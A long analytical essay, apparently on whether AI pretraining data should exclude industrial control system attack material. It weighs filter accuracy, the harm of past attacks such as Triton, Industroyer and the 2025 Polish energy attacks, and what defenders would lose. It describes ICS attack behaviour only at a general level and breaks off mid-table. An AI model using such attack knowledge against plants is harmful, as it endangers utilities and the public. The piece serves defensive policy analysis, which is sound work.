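In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were targeting a widely used family of controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes the attackers' behaviour so that plant owners can detect it. According to the NSA's announcement, the recommended measures include installing security updates, taking controllers off the internet where possible and watching for unusual activity. A filter should keep the advisory because its main use is clearly defensive.

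A classifier could still easily confuse an advisory with a dissection, because both name products and describe what attackers do to them. CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022), the warning about Pipedream, lists specific controller models and explains that the attackers' console imitated the interface of the device under attack, but it doesn't explain how to build such a console. A human expert would notice that omission at once, but a small classifier might give more weight to the vocabulary.

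**An academic paper demonstrating PLC malware.** In a typical paper, researchers write a malicious program for a controller, run it in a laboratory and suggest defences. Their purpose is protective, but the method section may contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. *ICSREF* (2018) describes a way to automate the analysis of compiled controller programs, so that a person can find out what a program does without its source code. Investigators could use this to understand an attack in time to respond, but the paper acknowledges that malware designers could use it too.

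The definition doesn't clearly classify such a paper, because the paper's main use depends on who reads it. The most workable rule is probably to treat the paper as a dissection and any attack program published with it as attack code. A filter that worked on passages instead of whole documents might be able to remove the method and keep the defences.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use on industrial systems. Security staff use it as a shared vocabulary. One entry in Dragos' copy, *MITRE ATT&CK for ICS*, explains that an attacker might put a device into the mode meant for installing new firmware, its built-in software. A protection relay in that mode may stop monitoring the process. The entry doesn't explain how to do this to any particular relay.

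A filter should keep the catalogue, since it is general and mostly useful for defence. But it would be one of the easiest documents to remove by mistake, because it mentions attackers and industrial devices throughout. A classifier that learned to associate those terms with danger would probably give it a high score.

**A library that reads and writes controller memory** is engineering documentation under the definition, even though attackers can use it too. Engineers use such libraries to log measurements, test equipment and connect controllers to other software. Attackers used one in the 2026 campaign, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. Wylie says manufacturers' own programming software similarly has the industrial functions of malware without being malicious.

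SecurityWeek's *Triton ICS Malware Developed Using Legitimate Code* reports that Triton's makers also took apart a legitimate software file to learn how the safety controllers worked. A filter that removed everything that had helped an attacker would have to remove a good part of industrial engineering material.

The library is a simple case for the definition but a difficult one for a classifier, because a script that uses it to change a value in a controller might be a repair, a test or an attack. The script's names and comments are unreliable evidence because attackers can choose them. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the attackers in the 2026 campaign disguised their scripts as monitoring tools.

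### How well existing filters find malware

Developers have already removed malware from training data for code models. *StarCoder* (2023) removed 654 files that a scanning tool had marked as unsafe, and warned that malicious code might remain. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) used an antivirus program to check its training data for known malware signatures, which are patterns typical of particular malicious programs. It left out signatures that were likely to produce false alarms, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

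Signature matching suits the Triton leak and other well-known code, because a signature can find copies wherever people have posted them. It is less reliable for code that someone has rewritten, and it can't recognise an exploit that nobody has catalogued.

A filter needs a classifier that generalises from examples if it is to find unfamiliar code. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should be fairly straightforward for ordinary cybersecurity. It says that exploits, attack techniques and hacking tools seem easy to detect, and that a filter could miss a moderate share of them and still work, because models need many examples to learn something. But it considers technical details of real incidents more debatable, and dissections of Stuxnet or Triton consist of such details.

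In *SourceFinder*, Rokon, Islam and colleagues (2020) tested how well a classifier can find malware among public software projects. They searched a code-hosting site of 32 million projects for 137 keywords, such as the names of malware types, and collected about 97,000 results. The classifier marked 7,504 of these as malware. When tested on projects that experts had labelled, 89% of the projects it marked as malware were malware (its precision), and it found 86% of the malware in the set (its recall).

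The test that produced those good results left out the difficult cases. Rokon and colleagues had three computer scientists examine 2,600 projects and label only those they were certain about. They kept the labels on which all three agreed, which left 2,013 projects. Apart from a few duplicates, the missing projects were ones the experts disagreed on or declined to judge. The advisory, the academic paper and the controller library would probably be in that group if they were software projects.

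The classifier also relied on titles, descriptions, file names and similar information. It could find malware because many authors openly call it malware. *Unveiling A Hidden Risk* (2024) looked for malicious projects that their developers present as educational. ChatGPT identified 9,294 of them, and a manual check of 100 found it was right 85% of the time. An author who describes an attack tool as a maintenance utility would be harder to catch.

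The structure of code might help a filter recognise industrial malware. Edwards (2025), in *Code Modularity as a Heuristic for Malware Design*, observed that such malware often consists of a central loader that runs interchangeable modules. But plenty of ordinary software has a similar structure, so a filter could use it only as one signal among several.

None of these tests focused on industrial code, and there are few examples to train a filter on. *MASCOT* (2025) collected the source code of 6,032 pieces of Windows malware, while Dragos recognises nine pieces of ICS malware. Adding the public exploits brings the ICS total into the hundreds. O'Brien and colleagues started their biological weapons filter with more than 24,000 papers that experts had already selected.

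### Why rare targets are hard to filter

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the documents it removes if its targets are rare. Suppose that 20,000 documents in a training set of 1 billion are attack material. These figures and the error rates that follow are invented. The known public exploits number only in the hundreds, but copies, adaptations and translations could multiply them many times.

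Let *T* be the number of targets, *N* the number of other documents, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of other documents that the classifier wrongly marks. The precision is then

*rT* / (*rT* + *fN*).

A classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds 19,000 of the 20,000 targets. It also wrongly flags about 1 million of the other 999,980,000 documents, so fewer than 2% of the documents it removes are targets. It would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 50,000 to raise that share to half.

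A keyword search that takes little compute helps a great deal when run before the classifier, which is why O'Brien and colleagues used one. Suppose the search passes only 1 million documents to the classifier, including 98% of the targets. The classifier then has to separate 19,600 targets from 980,400 other documents. With 95% recall, it removes about 18,600 targets. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the earlier rate, it wrongly removes only about 9,800 documents. Precision rises to about 65%, and the whole filter still removes 93% of the targets.

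This depends heavily on how selective the keywords are. As in the example, O'Brien and colleagues' list found about 98% of the targets in tests, but it also matched 8.42% of the documents in their main training set. If an industrial list matched the same share of a billion documents, the classifier would have to process 84 million. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly remove about 840,000, and precision would fall back to roughly 2%. Industrial terms are probably less common online than biological ones, so the real figure may lie in between, but a developer would have to measure it.

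The 9,800 mistakes also come mostly from documents about industrial equipment or its security. The keyword search sets aside pages such as recipes and football reports, which almost never contain several terms from its list of controller makes, protocol names and words for hacking. Among the documents that remain, the classifier is most likely to be wrong about the ones that resemble attack material. The next table divides the 980,400 documents into three groups, again with invented figures.

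| Harmless documents that match the keywords | Number | False-positive rate | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial security texts | 180,000 | 4% | 7,200 |
| Engineering documentation | 600,000 | 0.4% | 2,400 |
| Unrelated texts | 200,400 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Total | 980,400 | 1% | 9,800 |

About 98% of the mistakes in this example are industrial security or engineering texts. Different figures would change the proportions, but these two groups would still account for most of the mistakes unless the keywords were badly chosen. Losing 9,800 documents out of a billion would hardly affect a model's general abilities. But someone who protects a water plant could notice the loss, because the filter would remove 4% of the security texts, and those would tend to be the most detailed ones.

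### Where a filter could draw the line

A developer could probably remove most of the openly labelled attack code without losing much else. Signatures would find copies of known malware, and a classifier would find many of the exploits that are labelled as exploits. Triton's library is especially suitable for filtering because it handles a protocol that the manufacturer never published, so a filter could confuse few legitimate programs with it.

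Code for openly documented protocols is much harder to filter. A script that shuts off a boiler to damage a heating system may send the same commands as one that tests whether the boiler shuts off properly. The difference lies in what the person running the script wants and which boiler it reaches, so a better classifier would not solve the problem.

Dissections and advisories cannot be cleanly separated either, because analysts write about the same incident at every level of detail, from a newspaper paragraph to a hundred-page study, and there is no clear point where description becomes instructions. Any threshold the developer sets will fall somewhere in the middle of the literature that industrial defenders read.

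The first premise therefore holds for a narrow filter that removes only recognisable attack code. That filter would leave the dissections in place, and a model that is good at programming may be able to turn a detailed explanation back into code. A broader filter could remove the dissections, but it would also remove many advisories and research papers.

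## How severe the harm could be

The second premise is that attack material could enable severe harm. Severity can be measured in three ways. Recorded harm is the damage that past attacks have done. The plausible worst case is the most damage that an attack could do under assumptions that engineers find credible. Expected harm is the loss from each kind of attack multiplied by its probability in a given year, added up across all kinds of attack. These measures can differ greatly for the same danger. Asteroids, for example, have killed almost nobody in recorded history, but a large one could kill billions.

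### Recorded harm

The malware attacks on record did limited damage. Stuxnet may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, Industroyer cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, Triton shut down a petrochemical plant, and FrostyGoop left apartment buildings in Lviv without heat for up to two days. Attackers without specialised malware have also caused harm. Hemsley and Fisher report that the man who interfered with sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in 2000 released millions of gallons of untreated sewage into parks and waterways, although their own timeline puts it at just over 265,000 gallons. They also describe an intrusion at an unnamed water company, reported by Verizon in 2016, in which the attackers changed the amounts of chemicals going into the water supply. Verizon thought that the community could have suffered serious consequences if the attackers had had a little more time and knowledge.

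A much broader attack took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The team compared the attacks to arson because the attackers' only aim was to destroy.

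At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled controllers and other devices. The grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Losing all 30 farms would still not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase the data on the company's computers, but security software stopped the erasing program on more than 100 machines where it was already running.

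CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attackers also hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treated water for the plant's own use. Staff, who began repairs while the attackers were still in the network, reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

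CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

An earlier attack, on a German steel mill, may have done more physical damage, but the evidence is thin. Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) described it in a few paragraphs of its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014). The attackers entered the office network through phishing emails and from there reached the production networks. Control components and whole systems then failed more and more often, until staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. BSI reported "massive" damage and judged that the attackers knew both the control equipment and the production process in detail.

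The BSI did not name the mill or give a date or a repair cost. Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, noted that nobody could corroborate the story from other public information. They rated it "probably true", one step below "confirmed". They believed the attackers caused the damage deliberately but could not establish a motive. They also found the type of furnace unclear, but that ambiguity came from their translation. The German original uses the ordinary word for a blast furnace.

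Little more has come out since. Lee wrote in 2015 that neither the BSI nor the mill had released further details, and criticised a trade article that had used anonymous rumours to call the attack an inside job. De Tomas Colatin's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)* noted that the German government never disclosed the extent of the damage. The case is reasonable evidence that attackers can wreck industrial equipment outside a nuclear programme, but it doesn't provide enough information to estimate the cost of such damage.

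No investigator of these attacks attributed a death to them. Hemsley and Fisher describe no deaths in the incidents they cover from Maroochy Shire in 2000 to the Kyiv blackout in 2016. No injuries were reported at the steel mill, according to PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage*. Lee and colleagues credited the mill's physical safety systems for this.

This doesn't prove that nobody has died. A winter power cut can contribute to a death that nobody traces to an attack, and owners may not recognise an attack at all. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance, and its managers first assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about similar events elsewhere. Conversely, many press reports blamed hackers for the 2008 explosion of a Turkish oil pipeline, but Hemsley and Fisher conclude that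 a physical attack caused it.

### The Aurora test and the blackout scenario

The best-known demonstration of physical damage is the 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory. Researchers operated a circuit breaker between a generator and the grid in a way that put heavy mechanical stress on the generator. According to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, this eventually damaged the generator and caused concern throughout the industry. Control Global, a trade publication, reported that a 5,000-horsepower diesel engine drove the generator and that the whole unit had to be scrapped. The surrounding grid was not noticeably affected.

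Engineers have argued about how realistic the test was. In *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, Zeller (2011) wrote that the test lacked obvious protections, including limits on vibration and engine speed, and that the researchers had disabled an important safeguard as part of the simulated attack. Control Global published a reply saying that independent consultants had set up the protection to industry standards, and that everything normally found on such a generator was switched on. The two accounts contradict each other on the vibration sensors. Both may be right about the disabled safeguard, if it was on at first and the simulated attackers then switched it off.

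Zeller, who worked for a company that makes protective relays, thought that existing products and good security could prevent such an attack. Real attackers would need to understand the local grid and get through several layers of security that the test treated as trivial. But he conceded that standard generator protection would not stop a well-executed attack. Operators have wrecked equipment by accidentally making the same error, so the physics is not in dispute. It is still uncertain how many generators real attackers could reach.

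The London insurance market Lloyd's (2015) and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies estimated the cost of damage to many generators at once. In their scenario, attackers disable 50 of the almost 700 generators in the northeastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days (Fortune, 2015). The blackout leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC without power. Ports close, electric pumps stop supplying water, and more people die as health and safety systems fail.

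Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) estimates that an attack on power generators would cause an economic loss of $243 billion, or about $2,600 for each person without power. In a more extreme version, the attackers disable twice as many generators and the loss exceeds $1 trillion. The report gives an insured loss of $71.1 billion and calls the attack improbable but technically possible.

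These losses depend on the demanding assumption that attackers damage generators at many sites before anyone stops them. In the Ukrainian grid attacks, by contrast, the attackers opened breakers, and crews restored power within hours. The study is a useful estimate of what widespread physical damage would cost, but it offers little evidence that attackers could cause it.

### Why most attacks end in short outages

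One objection to the second premise is that industrial plants limit the damage on their own. Engineers design them to survive stuck valves, failed sensors and operators' mistakes, and many attacks produce the same effects as these faults. Waterfall Security (2014), which sells industrial security products, describes several layers of protection, some for people and some for equipment. Some of this protection is purely mechanical, so an intruder can't disable it over a network. A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring. If an intruder at the pumping station described earlier kept the pump running all night, an overflow pipe would drain the extra water before the tank burst.

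People can also take over from the computers, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015. Hemsley and Fisher cite an early estimate by Dragos that Industroyer could cause outages lasting hours, or up to a few days if attackers hit several sites at once. Dragos saw no evidence then that it could cause longer outages. It later estimated that outages could last months, but it assumed that transmission equipment would also be damaged.

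Differences between plants are a third limit on the harm. In the smaller Polish plant, the attackers could not connect to some of the motor controls. CERT Polska thought the attackers had probably not studied the equipment well enough. Some targets also pose little danger. In 2013, Iranian hackers gained access to the control system of a small dam near Rye Brook, New York. The system was under maintenance, so they could read its status but not operate anything. Hemsley and Fisher write that the dam was really a village's sluice gate and posed no significant threat to public safety.

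The objection explains the recorded harm well but is weaker as a forecast, because all of these limits can fail. An attacker may be able to disable some of the protection, staff may be unable to reach a hundred sites in one night, and some attacks do not depend on differences between plants.

### Safety controllers and shared equipment

Triton is the clearest evidence that attackers will target safety systems. The August 2026 warning from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also covers safety controllers. It said staff could be injured if attackers tampered with emergency shutdown systems or the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The agencies described the activity so far as mainly reconnaissance and preparation.

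In 2001, a blast furnace exploded at the Port Talbot steelworks in Wales, killing and injuring workers. The accident had nothing to do with hacking, but Lee and colleagues used it to illustrate the possible effects of losing control of a furnace. An attacker who disabled a safety controller would remove only one layer of protection against such an accident, and relief valves and alert operators might still prevent it. But safety engineers calculate the risk of a disaster by assuming that separate layers rarely fail together, and an attacker can deliberately make them do so.

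The Polish attacks also show how shared equipment can increase the damage. Most of the affected wind and solar farms used the same make of controller, and all of them used the same type of device to connect older equipment to the network. Many of these devices still had their default passwords. The attackers could therefore repeat the same actions at many sites, and CERT Polska concluded that they had automated at least part of them. They did not need to know how each farm operated because they only wanted to disable its devices.

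Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number of separate failures. Suppose that each of 30 plants has a 1% chance of an outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, usually at most one plant is down at a time, and its neighbours can make up the lost output. If the outages would instead come from one group exploiting a flaw that all 30 share, there is a 1% chance each year that they all stop on the same day. The expected number of outages is 0.3 a year in both cases, but in the second case no neighbour can help, and all the owners need repair crews and spare parts at the same time.

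The harm from an attack depends on how much the affected plants supply. Poland could have managed without the 30 affected wind and solar farms. The controllers in the August 2026 warning are more worrying because manufacturers, power companies, water utilities and chemical plants all use them. Still, an attacker would have to find vulnerable devices at many important sites, and owners have disconnected some of the controllers from the internet.

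### Damage that backups cannot repair

Attacks on office computers can be very costly without destroying anything physical. In 2012, malware called Shamoon overwrote the data on more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Hemsley and Fisher found no evidence that it directly affected the company's industrial controls. After such an attack, a company can replace the computers and restore its files if it kept good backups. Without backups, the files may be lost permanently, but the wells, pipes and pumps still work.

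The same distinction applies to industrial equipment. The smaller Polish plant recovered quickly because the attackers had changed how its controllers operated, and the staff had backups of the control programs. A backup would not have helped if the turbine itself had been damaged. It would have had to be repaired, or a new one built, delivered and installed. The scrapped engine in the Aurora test and whatever broke at the German steel mill were physical damage of this kind. Injuries and deaths are the extreme case, since money and work cannot reverse them.

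An attacker can also disable a controller without physically breaking it, by corrupting its built-in software so badly that it no longer starts. SecurityWeek reported that the Polish attacks permanently damaged some industrial devices. One controller at the smaller plant would not start even after a factory reset. Replacing one such device is routine if the owner has a spare, but replacing hundreds at once could take much longer.

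Slow patching adds to the danger because it gives attackers more time to use each flaw. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of exploiting a particular flaw at a plant. The total chance is below 0.2% if the owner fixes the flaw within a month, but about 18% if it stays open for ten years. According to the US agencies, the attackers in the 2026 campaign looked for controllers with outdated software and known flaws.

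Installing updates is also not always enough. Some of the controllers at the Polish farms could check whether new built-in software came from the manufacturer, but the owners had to switch the check on, and none had. CERT Polska found that the network misconfiguration behind the attack on the smaller plant was common at other Polish organisations, and believed it was widespread abroad. The attackers' route into that plant is now public, so every owner with the same misconfiguration has to fix it before someone else tries that route.

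### Expected harm

Insurance data allow a rough estimate of the expected loss. For Dragos, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan modelled the financial risk using a decade of breach and claims data. According to Help Net Security's *Global OT cyber risk could top $329 billion, new report warns*, the average annual risk worldwide is $12.7 billion counting only incidents that led to business interruption claims, and $31.1 billion counting all incidents that involve OT. Dragos estimates that a severe event, of a kind expected once in 250 years, would cause $329.5 billion in losses.

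Multiplying that loss by its annual probability of 0.4% gives about $1.3 billion a year. Lincoln Daily News reported that the blackout scenario's makers placed it within the once-in-200-years range for which insurers should prepare. If that means a 0.5% chance each year, the scenario's $243 billion loss averages about $1.2 billion a year. Both results are far below the $31.1 billion for all incidents, which suggests that frequent, less dramatic events account for most of the expected financial loss. But each calculation covers a single event and leaves out rarer and larger ones.

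These figures also don't measure exactly what the second premise is about. Incidents involving OT are a much wider category than attacks on controllers, and a financial model does not capture the value of lost lives. Dragos sells industrial security and benefits from high estimates, though the claims data came from Marsh McLennan. Past claims may be a poor guide if attackers' abilities are changing quickly.

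The historical record doesn't establish the probability of a disaster either. Suppose that attacks on industrial controllers caused no mass-casualty disasters in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, and that the annual probability *p* of one was constant. The chance of 26 years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)²⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%. The record is therefore strong evidence only against annual risks higher than that. It is compatible with an annual risk of 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000, and the expected harm differs a hundredfold between the two.

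The second premise is well supported if "severe" refers to the plausible worst case, but recorded harm alone would not justify it. The relevant measure for a pretraining filter is the expected harm from attacks that attack material makes more likely. This material is more useful for stopping or disabling controllers than for planned destruction, and most recorded attacks that stopped or disabled controllers ended in short outages. The main exception is an attack on many similar controllers at once, which takes little knowledge of any single plant and could be severe if enough people depended on those controllers.

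## The defenders who would lose access to the knowledge

The third premise is that few defenders would lose much if models did not know attack material. Workforce figures can be used to check roughly whether "few" is right. How much defenders would lose depends on what they use the knowledge for and whether they could get it elsewhere.

### How many industrial specialists there are

Industrial security is a small branch of the security profession, but its size is hard to establish. Estimates for the whole profession often count unfilled jobs rather than people employed. The blog Secure IoT Office gives the usual range as 3 to 4 million unfilled positions worldwide. The profession presumably employs millions of people, although the vacancy count depends on what counts as a security job and whether employers would really fill every opening.

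SANS's annual survey of people who work in industrial security had just over 330 respondents in 2025, according to Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025). Its 2026 survey of the general security workforce had nearly 1,000. These respondent counts don't measure the share of security staff who work on industrial systems. Dragos counted 1,600 members in 60 countries in OT-CERT, its programme for industrial sites that are short of security resources, but this count leaves out specialists who never joined and probably includes many people who aren't specialists.

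The count also depends on who qualifies as a specialist. An engineer who sets the passwords on a plant's controllers does security work but may never appear in a security survey. A reasonable guess is tens of thousands of specialists among millions of security staff, though a number five times higher or lower would also fit these figures.

Many plants have no specialist team. In a 2023 SANS survey, 43% of respondents named a general cybersecurity provider as a first source of help, 36% named a control-system manufacturer, and only 25% named their own dedicated industrial security team. People who answer such surveys probably care more about industrial security than the average plant owner, so the true share of plants with a team may be lower.

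### How many people each defender protects

A small workforce can protect a large population, because analysts at a security company may write a detection rule once and run it at hundreds of plants. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten analysts write the rules for 400 utilities that serve 25,000 people each, or 10 million people in total. Suppose also that the analysts write weaker rules because they use an AI tool trained without attack material. If those rules let through one more attack every ten years, and each such attack cuts off one utility, an average of 2,500 more people a year lose service.

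An outage of this kind is the same sort of harm that the filter is meant to prevent. In the inequality Δ*p* × *H* > *C*, it can count as part of the cost *C* or as a reduction in Δ*p*, but not as both.

The real concentration may be even greater. The AI developer Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking abilities so they can secure their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a meeting of utilities from 40 US states and Washington DC that together serve more than half the country's population. Both companies were promoting their security programmes, and Anthropic's figure is a worst case. Still, a few suppliers and large utilities clearly protect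 a great many people.

A breach at a small utility can also affect people the utility doesn't serve. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an intrusion at Littleton Electric Light & Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had access to the utility's industrial network for nearly a year. The group wanted information about operating procedures and the energy grid's layout that would help in planning attacks elsewhere.

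### Which defensive tasks need attack material

A filter would leave most engineering documentation and advisories in the training data, apart from any it removed by mistake. A model that learned about industrial control systems only from these would be nearly as useful as an unfiltered one for some defensive tasks. Defenders would lose more if the filter were broad enough to remove technical analyses of attacks as well.

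A detection rule specifies when monitoring software should raise an alarm. Some rules detect behaviour that is abnormal for a particular plant, such as a new control program arriving at a PLC when no maintenance is scheduled. Writing these requires engineering documentation and knowledge of the plant. Other rules detect traces of known malware, which advisories often list. Documentation is not enough when the malware uses an unpublished protocol, as Triton did. A model trained on neither Triton's leaked code nor analyses of the malware could do little to help a defender interpret that traffic.

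Analysts who study captured malware already have the attack material and can give it to the model. To work out what the program does, the model needs to read code well and know the protocols involved, and documentation covers much of this. A model trained on filtered data would be worse at recognising related malware. To tell whether a new program borrows from Industroyer, it needs a detailed description of Industroyer, which a broad filter would remove from its training data. The analyst could supply that description, but only after suspecting the connection.

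Testing a plant's defences takes the most attack knowledge of any defensive work, but testers need less of it when the plant is running, because crashing a working controller would cause the outage the owner wanted to prevent. Much of their work therefore consists of looking for exposed devices, weak passwords and poor separation between networks, and a model can help with all of that without knowing any attack code. In a laboratory, where testers can safely try to break the equipment, they need working exploits to find out whether a security update or a detection product works, and no manual can replace those. Testers can still download public exploits, but a filtered model would be less help in adapting them.

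Staff use exercises to rehearse their response to an attack. Case histories and advisories provide enough material for a realistic scenario, but knowing how the plant would respond is harder. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reported that only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for emerging threats. Those who included frontline technicians in their exercises were nearly 1.7 times more likely to report strong readiness. Respondents rated their own readiness, and well-run organisations may be more likely to invite technicians, but the result is consistent with the idea that exercises depend more on plant knowledge than on attack code.

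People who learn on their own with a chatbot as a tutor would lose more than students in courses. An introductory course can explain Stuxnet from case histories. An advanced course may have students take malware apart, but the teacher can hand out the sample. After broad filtering, a chatbot might be able to tell a learner that Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuge rotors but not how it hid the change from operators.

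Some evidence suggests that information about attacks helps defenders. SANS (2025) reported that using threat intelligence specific to industrial systems correlated strongly with better detection, wider monitoring and faster division of networks into separate zones. Organisations that pay for such intelligence probably spend more on security in general, which could explain part of the correlation. SANS also wrote that how well owners contained industrial intrusions depended on the structure of the network rather than on tools, intelligence or staffing. The two findings are compatible because detecting an intruder and containing one are different problems.

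Threat intelligence also reaches defenders mostly as recent reports, which are newer than a model's training data. In the 2023 SANS survey, 61% of respondents used publicly available intelligence, the most common source. Filtering a training set would leave those reports on the web, but defenders would lose a model trained on such reports.

### Utilities without specialists

Workforce figures leave out the people who might benefit most from a knowledgeable model. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* points out that owners of critical infrastructure range from major firms to one-person water authorities. Someone who runs a small water system alone has no colleague to ask about malware such as FrostyGoop and no budget for a consultant. Unlike a specialist, this operator may not know that the relevant reports exist. A general chatbot may be their first adviser on industrial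 security.

AI could also make it worthwhile to protect equipment that the security industry has neglected. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that there may be only 12 examples of a given system in the world, yet a municipality may depend on them. Developing a security product for so few customers rarely pays, but AI agents could tailor protection to each one.

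This is a serious objection to the premise as it stands, because a count of specialists misses many of the people who defend plants. How much it weighs against a filter depends on what these utilities would ask a model to do. Recent attacks suggest that they mainly need help with basic security. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet. Many had default passwords or none, and their owners had not separated them from other parts of the network. A model can explain how to fix all of these problems without having been trained on exploits.

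Utilities received similar help after attacks on US water systems. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, and says defenders used them to review code and system settings, check suspected flaws, and develop and confirm fixes. Checking whether a flaw is real can require some attack knowledge, but the other tasks depend on general programming skill and an understanding of the equipment.

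Wieczorek's rare systems support the same conclusion, since a model needs to know how an unusual controller works to protect it. But they also show how a filter's mistakes could hurt small utilities. If only three public documents describe a controller and the filter wrongly removes two of them, the model loses most of what it could have learned about that equipment. The same two mistakes would hardly matter for a popular product with thousands of pages written about it. A developer who measured only the total number of wrongly removed documents would not notice the difference.

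The lone operator may also need help recognising an attack. SANS noted that in many cases nobody at the plant knew what they were looking at. The managers of the smaller Polish heating plant, for example, did not suspect an attack at first. A model trained on the history of industrial attacks could suggest an attack as a possible cause and tell the operator whom to call. News stories and government warnings contain enough information for this, so a narrow filter would do little harm. A broad filter could do more harm, especially if it misclassified warnings as detailed technical analyses of attacks.

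### The OT Cybersecurity Coalition's report

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. The coalition says attackers already use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. It wants US policy on AI security to treat keeping essential services running as a central aim. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, the use of AI for defence in industrial settings, and resilience during disruptions.

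According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), the coalition's proposals include more secure product design, protection for old equipment that nobody can update, and better funding for infrastructure owners with few resources. The coalition also cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Many owners may therefore lack the fallback that Ukraine's utilities had in 2015.

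The report shows that people who work in the field think under-resourced owners need help and that AI should be part of it, which supports part of the small-utility objection. It gives less support to the claim that the AI must be trained on attack material. Money, better product design and practice at manual operation would help a utility just as much if its chatbot had been trained without material on Triton.

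John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations were good advice but 15 or 20 years late. Owners often can't replace old systems, and sometimes can't isolate them from the network without disrupting essential services. If Strand is right, many utilities already know what is wrong but lack a safe way to fix it, and more knowledge of attacks would not solve that problem.

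### Supplying the documents when they are needed

One reply to the objection is that defenders can give a filtered model the missing documents when they use it, since a model can work with text it was not trained on. This is a small inconvenience for specialists. A company like Dragos has its own malware samples and reports and can connect them to whatever model it uses.

A lone operator would need somebody else to choose the documents, and some organisations could already do this. Dragos gives small water, power and natural gas providers, those with annual revenue under $100 million, free access to its monitoring software and threat intelligence. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) provides threat intelligence and help with incidents to thousands of American public bodies, including utilities. Either could offer a chatbot that searches a library of attack reports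 before answering, so the operator would only have to describe the problem.

General security providers might lose more than either group. They are the most common first source of help in the 2023 SANS survey, yet many work mainly on office networks. Their staff know enough to ask a model detailed questions about industrial malware, but may lack their own library to look up the answers. A broad filter would make a model less useful to them until they built or bought such a library.

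### Vetted access to an unfiltered model

The other reply is that a developer can keep an unfiltered model for defenders whose identity and work it has checked. Developers already run similar programmes for models with strong hacking skills, and the vetting would be much the same. But those programmes loosen a model's safeguards rather than restore missing knowledge, so a developer would also have to produce a second version of the filtered model, for instance by training a copy on the removed text.

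Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, but no utility. One person told Nextgov/FCW that the people deciding on initial access "weren't thinking in those terms" (*Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power and water, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

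Glasswing's selection favours organisations whose failure would affect many people. A water authority with 3,000 customers is unlikely to qualify, but the company that makes its control software might. The authority would then benefit from the company's fixes without using the model, if someone installed them.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to many more applicants. Anthropic divided it into three tiers in October 2026 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The table summarises the conditions in its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

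| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
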